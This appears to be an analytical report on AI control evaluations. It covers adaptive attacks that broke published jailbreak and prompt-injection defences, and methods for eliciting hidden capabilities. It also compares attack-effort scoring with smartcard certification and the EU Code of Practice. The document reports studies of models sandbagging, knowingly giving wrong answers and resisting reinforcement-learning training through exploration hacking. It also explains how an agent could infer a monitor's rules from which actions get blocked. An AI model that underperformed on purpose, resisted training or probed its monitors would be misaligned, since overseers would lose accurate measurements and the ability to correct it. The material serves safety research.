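Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had undergone such tests, and circumvented every one. Most left a model no more robust than an ordinary one.

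Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defence without asking what needed to change, so the attack was not adapted to the new defence. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If they are right, this is a serious problem for an automated safety researcher that needs a new score for every defence it proposes.

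### Twelve language-model defences

Research on language models repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complained that many designers were testing defences against fixed collections of old attacks, or against generic automated attacks that used little compute. They judged adaptive testing to be in a worse state than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

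The researchers selected twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction planted in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. For each defence, they chose the attack they expected to work best, drawing on three kinds of automated method and on human attackers. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, rather than how much computing power it took to break. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, since the models that usually grade such tests can make mistakes or be manipulated themselves.

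Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, most had rates above 90%.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on earlier attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector that screens inputs or outputs | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
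| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Success rates rose sharply when the attacks were adaptive rather than static. Against static attacks from a standard benchmark, two of the prompt-based defences had allowed success rates as low as 1%, and the reported rate for one of the trained models was 2%. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's own test procedure where they could, so the figures cannot be used to rank the twelve defences.

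They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, whereas the search was a single method, so part of the gap may come from the number and variety of human attempts rather than from greater skill. Even so, a company that relied on the automated search alone would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses people found.

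The attacker in these experiments was an outsider trying to manipulate a model, whereas in a control evaluation the attacker is the model itself, so a 90% success rate in these experiments does not predict how often an AI would get past a monitor. The results are relevant to control because they show how much a static test can understate H(d), even when competent researchers run it in good faith.

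### Specifying adaptive tests in 2026

Researchers have since begun to write down what an adaptive test should contain. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol that names the defences to test and gives the attacker full knowledge of the rules they enforce. It calls for several kinds of attack. Testers have to report the attack success rate, how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks the user for approval and how much the defence costs to run. The protocol also states in advance what a good or bad result would mean, which makes it harder to explain away a bad one.

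*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives a more detailed specification for a single defence. Its adaptive test uses six attack methods that need no access to the model's internals and are not on the list of attacks used for training. The test has 40 cases, ten in each of four simulated environments, and its fixed settings make the results repeatable. But 40 cases is a small sample. Even if every attack failed on 40 independent cases, a true success rate of up to about 7% would be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level. A fixed list of methods also can't replace studying each new defence, as the thirteen image defences showed.

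Some recent defences have held up better than the twelve from 2025. Narisetty and colleagues applied their protocol to Progent, which checks every action an agent proposes against explicit rules enforced outside the model. A language model writes and updates the rules. Averaged over three runs, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% of the time with Progent. An attack designed to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

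The last figure is odd, because an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack. It means the new attack was weaker on average than the standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues accept that their low number may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Taking the better of the two attacks for each of the three simulated applications gives a success rate of about 4.8%. In one of those applications, no attack worked even without the defence, so that application could not test Progent.

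The experiment has other considerable limits. The agent was a small model, the researchers tried only one handmade adaptive attack design, and Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues also work for a company that builds security tools on this approach. Their result is encouraging, but the experiment falls far short of the tests that the twelve earlier defences failed.

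Where a proof is available, it gives stronger assurance than a test. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines an empirically tested defence with a proven boundary. The tested defence stopped 94% of injected instructions in a static test and 87% under adaptive attack, so the share that got through roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%. The boundary guarantees that untrusted text cannot authorise an action, and all 12 adaptive attempts to break that guarantee failed. Twelve failed attempts would be weak evidence on their own, but the proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried. However, it covers only that one property, and the attacks that got past the tested defence did not need to violate it.

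Safety measures usually come in layers, which complicates the test. Suppose two layers each let through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get through both. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, more will:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With ρ = 0.5, the combined failure rate is 5.5%, more than five times the rate for independent layers.

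Even this formula can mislead, because it assumes both layers receive the same input. An attacker who optimises against each layer separately produces different inputs for each, but an attack on the whole system has to get past every layer at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a stack of seven safeguards on two older open models in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the attack success rate estimated from the separate layers was lower than the rate measured against the whole stack. A red team therefore has to attack the complete defence as the company will deploy it.

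Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that one adaptive attack is not enough to test a defence. The strongest layer reduced the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second attack of a different kind succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Both attackers knew the defence, so the variety of attacks matters as well as the knowledge and effort behind them.

### When the AI knows less than the red team

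One objection is that a real AI might know much less about its safeguards than a red team that has read the code. In Redwood Research's essay, Shlegeris responds by citing the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who heard from a former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre that the standard assumption there was that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. Shlegeris concedes that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because developers may be able to control what their AIs learn much better than the United States could control what reached the Kremlin.

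For instance, a company can leave descriptions of its monitor out of the training data and keep the monitor's instructions out of the files its agents read. If this prevents the AI from learning how the monitor works, a fully informed red team may find attacks that the AI would never discover, and the company may pay for protection it does not need.

One of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested depended on a hidden check. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore prevented some attacks, but most still succeeded.

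Other defences may depend on secrecy much more. If q is the probability that the AI knows the defence, the expected harm is:

q × (harm if it knows) + (1 − q) × (harm if it does not)

Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time when the AI doesn't know the defence and 40% of the time when it does. If there is a 10% probability that the AI knows the defence, the expected success rate is 5.8%, nearly three times the rate for an AI that doesn't know it. A developer who wants credit for keeping the defence secret therefore needs good evidence that this probability is small, as well as test results for both kinds of attacker.

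Carlini and colleagues suggest two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to learn anything about it. Randomness that the system generates anew each time can meet both conditions, even if the attacker knows the odds. A single random value that the system adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the outputs with what they should have been.

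In AI control, a random choice of which actions to inspect is a good candidate for a secret the defence can rely on, because an AI that knows people check one action in a hundred still doesn't know which one they will check next. The monitor's instructions are a poorer candidate. An agent that sees which of its actions the monitor blocks can gradually work out what the monitor looks for. The company can rewrite the instructions, but that changes the defence, which must then be tested with a new adaptive attack.

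It is hard to verify that an AI does not know something. Testers can question it about the monitor, but a model working against them has good reason to feign ignorance. They can search its training data for descriptions of the safety measures, but this won't reveal what the model has inferred. Any finding can also become outdated, for example if the model reads an incident report or some monitoring code during a task. As in Shannon's second answer, a designer should expect the model to learn about the safety measures eventually, even if it doesn't know about them now.

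Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system. A company can do this and still keep those details from its AI. The secrecy then provides some extra protection, and the reported attack success rate remains a fair guide even if the AI learns them.

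## Eliciting and training the attacking model

A red team can know everything about a defence and still attack it badly, because its attacks are only as good as the model that produces them. The simplest approach is to describe the goal to a capable model and ask it to attack. If this fails to produce good attacks, the model may be unable to do what the testers asked, it may be refusing because its developer trained it not to cause harm, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could.

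| Why the attack is poor | Remedy | Mistake if the testers overlook this reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the task as set | Clearer instructions, better tools, then training | They blame the model for a fault in the set-up |
| It refuses | Training to comply with such requests | They mistake good behaviour for lack of skill |
| It is holding back | Training on correct examples, or reinforcement learning | They record a hidden ability as missing |

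Testers can't always tell refusal from inability, because a model can refuse without saying so. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) gave leading models questions about hazardous biology in a simulated training run. Some models knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid revealing dangerous information. A tester who saw only the scores would have thought the models didn't know the answers.

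Training a model to stop refusing doesn't necessarily stop it from sandbagging either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) trained two models that were hiding abilities to answer harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the models' scores on other tests mostly fell too. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, often using examples much closer to the test.

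### Too little training and too much

In Redwood Research's essay, Shlegeris describes a method for measuring a possibly hostile model that combines two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce worked examples of success, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces the kinds that score well. Shlegeris wants good demonstrations, tasks that testers can grade reliably, and a gradual path from the model's first attempts to full performance.

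Training too little and training too much distort the result in opposite directions. If c is the share of attacks that would succeed if the model did its best in deployment, the measured share is:

ĉ = c − u + t

Here u is the ability that training failed to bring out, and t is the skill that training added. If c is 40%, u is 15 percentage points and t is 10, the testers measure 35% and cannot tell that they made two errors.

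In a control evaluation, failing to elicit an ability the AI has is more dangerous than training the attacking model in a skill the AI lacks. The first error makes the red team's attack fall further short of the AI's own. The second makes the attack stronger than the AI's, so the company pays for protection it doesn't need.

The main safeguard against overestimating the model is to use a large and varied set of tasks and keep some of them out of training. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of tasks before training. After training, it succeeds on 70% of the tasks it practised and 25% of those it has never seen. Much of the improvement on the practised tasks then comes from memorisation, so 25% is the better estimate of the model's ability.

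Even when the training and test tasks are separate, the 15-point rise on the unseen tasks could mean that the model had the ability all along or that it learned a general skill during training. Fast improvement suggests it already had the ability, since a model is unlikely to learn much chemistry from one worked example. Testers also need a third set of tasks for choosing among the model versions they save during training. If they choose by test score, they will tend to pick a version that was lucky on the test.

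### Password-locked models

Researchers can measure how much ability an elicitation method misses only if they already know what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore built models with a known hidden ability. They trained a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding experiment, the model had about seven times as many parameters as the weaker one it imitated.

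The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A convenient measure is the share of the gap that a method closes:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For example, a model that scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 65% after training has recovered 90% of the gap.

On tasks with long answers, such as code or mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a page of working. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

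Demonstrations from a mediocre model were less effective. The locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own best performance, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of a 2024 safety test of Claude 3, in which Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

How well reinforcement learning worked depended on how bad the locked model's first attempts were. It recovered most of the coding ability but was less effective on mathematics, where the model had learned to imitate such poor answers that it produced few correct ones for training to reinforce.

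A password lock is a simple way of hiding capabilities. The model follows a rule that researchers trained into it, and it has no goal of its own to protect. Researchers also added most of these locks to finished models. In a toy experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterward.

### One demonstration

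Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI set up a contest to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides some of its abilities. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged. To create false alarms, the team gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

Changing the prompt mostly misled the investigators. They tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, and one of the sandbagging models improved less than some ordinary models did.

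Training on one correct demonstration of the test task was much more effective. It raised both sandbagging models above the scores they reached with their passwords, although the researchers ran this experiment on one of them, Oak, only after the contest. Oak gained about 36 percentage points on a hacking exercise from the training, compared with 13 from the password. The training may have added skill, or the password may not have restored Oak's full ability. The researchers also selected the saved version that improved most on the test itself, which tends to inflate the gain.

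Ordinary models sometimes improved too, and one gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models came close to winning every game after a single demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. One demonstration can therefore be enough when the test has no variety.

Selective hiding was harder to undo. The other sandbagging model, Cedar, held back on many tasks, and training on almost any of them improved its performance on the rest. Oak held back only on the hacking exercise, and training on other tasks did not improve its performance on that exercise. A red team that has no demonstrations of the attack it wants and trains on a related task instead could miss an ability that the model hides selectively.

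Even after training, the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. That would suit a red team, which needs a strong attacker and doesn't have to prove that the model was sandbagging.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Demonstrations are a problem for measurement because they contain the skill that the testers are trying to measure. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, avoided this by editing a model's internal activity as it ran. They compared its activity when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, found a direction that separated the two, and set the model's position along that direction to the honest value. This edit can't supply the answer to a question because it doesn't depend on the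 question.

Across eleven password-locked models, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, about the same as supervised training. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that a similar edit at a single layer recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs.

However, the method needs examples of the model behaving honestly. Le and colleagues could get these with the password or an honest prompt. A red team with an unfamiliar model has no password and can't be sure that an honest prompt has worked. The edit also failed on circuit-broken models, in which extra training keeps diverting the internal activity and so undoes the correction.

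*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several elicitation methods on four versions of a Mistral model. An instruct model is a base model that has been trained to follow instructions. The table gives each model's accuracy after elicitation.

| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
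|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Supervised training of the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training adjustments to a few selected components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

No method was best for all four models. Supervised training did badly on both password-locked models, and on the base version it averaged 28%, with a spread of about 17 points over five runs. The demonstrations came from multiple-choice questions, which Greenblatt and colleagues had also found slow to work, and this may explain the apparent conflict with the 2024 results. Prompting, which had misled the investigators in Taylor's contest, did very well on the password-locked models.

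A red team should try several methods and keep the strongest. With supervised training alone, it would have estimated the password-locked instruct model's performance at 18%, when the model could reach at least 52%.

### Models that don't explore

Good demonstrations of an attack may not exist, and the red team then has to rely on reinforcement learning. In the version that Jang and colleagues studied, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and training compares the reward R for each attempt with the group's average:

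advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − average R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

If a model makes eight attempts at a task, each with a 25% chance of success, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, that falls below 1%. A model could therefore resist training by almost never trying the behaviour that the testers want to reinforce, which Jang and colleagues call exploration hacking.

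Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform on chosen tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden ability. On one set of programming tasks, a model that was only instructed to do badly recovered within 100 training steps, while a model trained to do badly stayed well below its normal level for more than 500.

Models resisted training more effectively when they behaved consistently. On multiple-choice biology questions, one model tried to pick any wrong answer, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another followed a fixed rule that ignored the content of the question, and its accuracy didn't improve. A fixed rule tends to give every attempt in a group the same reward.

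More realistic models underperformed only when a cue suggested a safety test. On a coding benchmark, one such model passed about 65% of test cases without the cue and 20% with it. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure if the researchers had thoroughly trained the model to underperform when it saw the cue. In a biology experiment with a search tool, the model improved on ordinary questions but got worse on those marked as tests, even though correct answers to both earned rewards.

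Supervised training worked where reinforcement learning had failed. Ten steps of training on correct examples raised the biology model's accuracy on marked questions from 80% to 98%. The coding model took about 100 steps, and its examples came from a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers had filtered those examples for quality, which may be why examples from a weaker model were enough here but not in the 2024 study.

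The type of reward also affects how easily a model can resist training. Jang and colleagues found resistance harder on tasks with many separate checks, because different attempts pass different checks and so rarely earn the same reward. A red team could therefore give its model partial credit for attacks that partly succeed.

These experiments used one family of models and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the researchers had trained the models to resist. The researchers also tested whether leading models would resist without being trained to. When they gave the models full information about the training and a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy dropped by up to 58 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. When told only that training was under way, the models rarely engaged in exploration hacking.

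In another test, twelve models could learn about their training by reading files. A judging model found exploration hacking in 23.3% of trials where the models had the most information and 17.9% where they had the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't resist spontaneously, but 17.9% is too high to dismiss. Google and Anthropic have also released more capable models since.

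Reinforcement learning also needs a grader that can judge the attempts. In *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026) found that a model generating ideas for machine-learning experiments could keep deliberately underperforming even when it was trained with a weaker model's scores as the reward.

### A red team that can outdo the AI

Elicitation matters so much because, according to Balesni and colleagues, any safety argument based on control requires the red team to be better than the AI at defeating the safety measures. If the red team isn't better, its failure to find a successful attack is weak evidence that the AI would fail too.

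They list four advantages of the red team that might make up for a difference in ability. The red team can try an attack, learn from its failure and try again, whereas a deployed AI will probably be caught. It can use information the AI lacks, such as the company's security procedures. It can use extra tools, such as a search engine. It can also get help from AI models that are less capable but trusted.

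Each of these advantages has limits. Some defences quietly replace suspicious work with a weaker model's output, so a deployed AI might make many failed attempts before anyone noticed. An agent doing research inside a company may also have access to a search engine and internal documents. Trusted models are usually trusted because they are weak, so they will tend to fall further behind as the most capable models improve. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered the four advantages a plausible reason to accept the condition. But they knew of no reliable way to show that a red team met it, and doubted that any could against a sufficiently capable AI.

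Human testers can avoid having to outdo the AI themselves by using a copy of it as the attacker. The copy has the same underlying skill as the original, and the four advantages could let it do better. But the testers have to bring out all of that skill and give the copy a plan as good as one the AI would make for itself.

Balesni and colleagues argue that supervised training can bring out the skill only if certain assumptions hold. The model must be unable to resist the training. The demonstrations must come from a source at least as capable as the model would be if it weren't holding back, and they must suit the model's best way of working. For example, a model might solve physics problems better by running simulations than by deriving exact solutions. If every demonstration uses derivations, training could steer the model away from its stronger method and lower its score.

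These assumptions become harder to satisfy as models surpass human experts. People can't demonstrate attacks beyond their own ability, and the attacks they can demonstrate may teach the model a worse approach than its own. On long tasks, the model is also responding to its own earlier work after a few steps, rather than to the demonstrations, and a capable model might notice the difference and start holding back again.

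Reinforcement learning can train the attacking model without expert demonstrations, as long as its attacks can be scored reliably. Control evaluations often allow this, because testers can check whether the harmful action succeeded and whether the monitor flagged it. The model still has to explore, and imperfect demonstrations may help. Greenblatt and colleagues found that supervised training on mediocre demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning, often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. A human team could therefore write attacks for the model to learn from and later surpass.

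Balesni and colleagues also suggest testing a series of models at regular steps in general ability. If dangerous skills rise steadily with general ability and then stall or fall in a larger model, that model may be sandbagging. This check can be done without a human who can match the model, but it requires comparable models and fairly predictable progress. It would also miss sandbagging that affected every model in the series equally.

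None of these methods shows whether the red team's plan is as good as the AI's would be. The testers can also ask the copy for plans, but a hostile model has reason to withhold its best ones. In the experiments on hidden ability, researchers could use the password to find the score they were trying to reach, but there is no comparable target for an AI's best plan.

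## How much effort the attack must get

Even a well-trained attacking model can fail because the red team stops too soon. Readers who are told only that no attack succeeded don't know whether the red team worked for an afternoon or a year, so they can't judge how close it came to H(d), the worst harm the rules permit.

Reporting only that an attack succeeded can leave out just as much. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system the institute tested. A pass-or-fail test would rate all those systems the same. But for biological misuse, an expert took 40 times as long to find one in one system as in another released six months earlier.

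Some testers now report the price of an attack instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This claim is weaker than calling the models secure, but it is more useful because a company worried about attackers with $50,000 can see that the test did not cover such attackers.

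### Risk as a function of compute

Cryptographers have long rated ciphers by their work factor, the amount of computation needed to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to jailbreaks. In its example, one model complies with a harmful request at once, and another refuses nine times before complying. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models a 100% attack success rate.

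In their experiments, an attack gets up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, and another model judges whether it worked. The researchers add up the computing operations that the attempts use. Passing text through a model takes roughly:

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, so a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 1.4 trillion operations on 100 tokens. For each number of attempts n, the researchers calculate two quantities and plot one against the other:

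- Risk is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within n attempts.
- Compute is the average number of operations spent on each request by then.

They call the result a risk-compute curve and summarise it by the compute at which risk first reaches 50%. The table gives this figure, in trillions of operations, for two of their three attacks. The template attack rewords a request using a ready-made pattern. The gradient attack uses the model's internals to search for text that makes the model comply, testing 128 candidates at every step.

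| Model | Template attack: success after ten attempts | Template attack: compute to 50% | Gradient attack: success after ten attempts | Gradient attack: compute to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised training | 50% | 52.4 | 31% | Not reached |
| Tulu 3, after its final training stage | 90% | 25.7 | 54% | 503.6 |
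| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model with the gradient attack took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smaller one. The larger model is about 15 times the size, and the compute for each step of this attack grows roughly in proportion to model size, so most of the increase comes from more compute per step rather than more steps. The compute needed for the template attack rose only 2.8-fold.

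Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break with templates but much easier to break with the gradient attack. Against the third attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, the ordinary version held up better at small budgets and the safety-trained version at larger ones, so a test at a single budget could have favoured either.

An attacker can choose the method that takes the least effort. For both versions of Qwen3-4B, the template attack took the least effort of the three routes to a 50% success rate, and the safety training raised that effort by only about 16%. Within the safety-trained model, the effort needed also varied by a factor of about five across types of harm.

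All these budgets are small. The gradient attack took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics chip to work through the 200 requests, or at most three minutes each. "Not reached" means only that ten attempts were not enough. Ehghaghi and colleagues also used no adaptive attacks and tested only open models with up to 8 billion parameters, so their figures are weak evidence of how much effort it takes to break a leading commercial system. Their measure also leaves out human time, which may be the larger part of the effort when an expert has to invent the attack.

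The earlier notation can include a budget, c. H(d, c) is then the worst harm that any permitted attack can do within that budget, and Ĥ(d, c) is the worst harm that the red team found within it.

A red team with several attacks should report the highest of the attacks' curves at each budget. If that curve is still rising at the largest budget, more effort would probably have done more harm. A flat curve is harder to interpret. Gradient attacks developed on a very small model and reused on Qwen3-8B levelled off at 15% success, but that was the limit of those attacks, and a different method might have succeeded much more often.

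Control evaluations need to change this approach, because a deployed AI may get only one try. The curve should show how harm rises with the compute used to prepare the attack policy, while the number of attempts at the real task stays fixed.

### How certification scores an attack

Security certification already uses a stated attack strength. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and their *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) explains how evaluators score a successful attack. They award points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge of the product and opportunity for access that the attack requires, so a high total means a difficult attack.

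The developer chooses in advance how strong an attacker the product must resist, and the product fails if any successful attack scores below the threshold for that level. At the most demanding level the threshold is 25 points, so a successful attack that scores 21 would fail the product.

Some types of product have their own tables. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes one for smartcards in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators score the work of finding the attack and the work of repeating it on another card, then add the two. They assume that a different attacker does the repeating, with step-by-step instructions from the first. For smartcards, "High" resistance starts at 31 points. (A European certification group endorsed this version in March 2025, but it becomes binding only when the European Commission adopts it.)

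| Factor | General method | Smartcards: finding the attack | Smartcards: repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 0 (under an hour) to 6 (over four months) | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
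| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 (under 10 cards) to 3 (over 100) | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | 0 (none) to 7 | 0 to 8 |

Smartcard evaluators may spend less time than the attacker they have in mind would. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip. If an attack would take longer, the evaluators can estimate how long from partial results, if they justify the estimate with measurements. A certificate is therefore based on a known amount of work and a written account of the easiest attack found. The developer may challenge that account before the certification body decides.

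The division between finding and repeating an attack resembles the one between planning and execution in a control evaluation. Common Criteria also awards points for "access" when an attack needs it for a long time or repeatedly, partly because this makes detection more likely. An AI that has to probe its monitor many times takes the same risk.

### Correcting for extra access

Smartcard evaluators sometimes receive open samples, versions of the product that let them run their own test software or bypass some of its protections. They can search an open sample for weak spots quickly and without destroying it, then use what they learn to attack the real product. A criminal would usually have no open sample, so ENISA requires two scores for any attack that relied on one.

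The first score estimates what an attacker would need without the sample. The second records what the evaluators did and adds points for obtaining a sample: 0 if anyone can obtain one, 2 if the developer supplies it under a confidentiality agreement, 5 if the developer limits it to a few approved organisations, and 9 if it never leaves the developer. The final rating is usually the lower of the two scores, because an attacker could steal a sample or bribe someone for it if that were easier.

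In this invented example, the evaluators found an attack in three weeks using a sample from the 5-point category. They estimate that without it they would have needed two months and about 50 cards.

| Factor | With the open sample | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack | 3 (under a month) | 5 (over a month) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 5 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 (restricted) | 2 (restricted) |
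| Cards used | 0 (under 10) | 2 (30 to 99) |
| Equipment | 3 (specialised) | 3 (specialised) |
| Open sample | 5 | 0 |
| **Finding the attack** | **18** | **17** |
| Repeating it: under a day (3), proficient (2), specialised equipment (4) | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **27** | **26** |

The rating is 26, which counts as "Moderate" resistance. A card that claimed "High" would fail by 5 points.

ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further analysis if they aren't. Evaluators take the lower score, with one exception. If the attack would be impractical without a sample, samples are not public, and the developer formally states that no card in use offers the same function, the evaluators disregard the sample and rate the attack as impractical. They must also consider "sibling products", similar cards already on sale with fewer protections, because an attacker could practise on those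 instead.

A red team that reads the monitor's code and practises against it has something much like an open sample. Control evaluations usually don't correct for this. ENISA's rule could be a compromise for a developer who wants credit for keeping the monitor secret. The developer would have to estimate how hard it would be for the AI to attack without the secret and how hard it would be for the AI to learn the secret, then accept the easier route as the result. A publicly available model similar to the monitor would count as a sibling product, since an AI could practise on it without seeing the original.

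Smartcard evaluators can base such estimates on long experience with thefts, prices and laboratory work. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that try to discover the safeguards placed on them, so the points for an AI's "open sample" would be largely guesswork at first.

### The EU's standard for elicitation

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which does not use points, is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to evaluate their models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The techniques must minimise the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging.

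Signatories must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant "misuse actors" could, and give the model the tools it is likely to have when it is used. Appendix 3.3 applies a similar standard to tests of safeguards, including tests under jailbreaks and other adversarial pressure.

The reference to misuse actors works well for a risk such as cybercrime, where testers can ask what resources a criminal group could have. It gives less guidance on loss of control, which the Code also covers, because the attacker may be the model itself. A control evaluation would have to rely on the more general wording about the state of the art and deception, and on the rule about likely tools.

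Public reports show how loosely developers can describe their elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares what eight developers had disclosed by late 2025. Anthropic reported results from five attempts at each question on a virology test, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also used specially trained models and extra software but didn't specify which tests each applied to. For the other five developers, the comparison lists nothing on elicitation, so an outsider can't tell whether they did any.

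Appendix 3.4 is more concrete, calling for adequate computing budgets and staff and giving at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Outside testers have had much less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo Research each had under a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

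Charnock and colleagues also found that the Code does not define "appropriate" access for evaluators. They propose three levels, from questions and answers only to full access to the model's internals and detailed information about it. They match these to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and acknowledge that the standards behind those terms may change.

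### Which is easier to check, and which ages better

A points table is easier for an outsider to check than a developer's claim of state-of-the-art elicitation. The outsider can add up the score, see which entry looks wrong and ask for the evidence behind it. The developer's claim has no itemized score, so a dispute over it quickly becomes an argument about what the best testers in the field were doing at the time.

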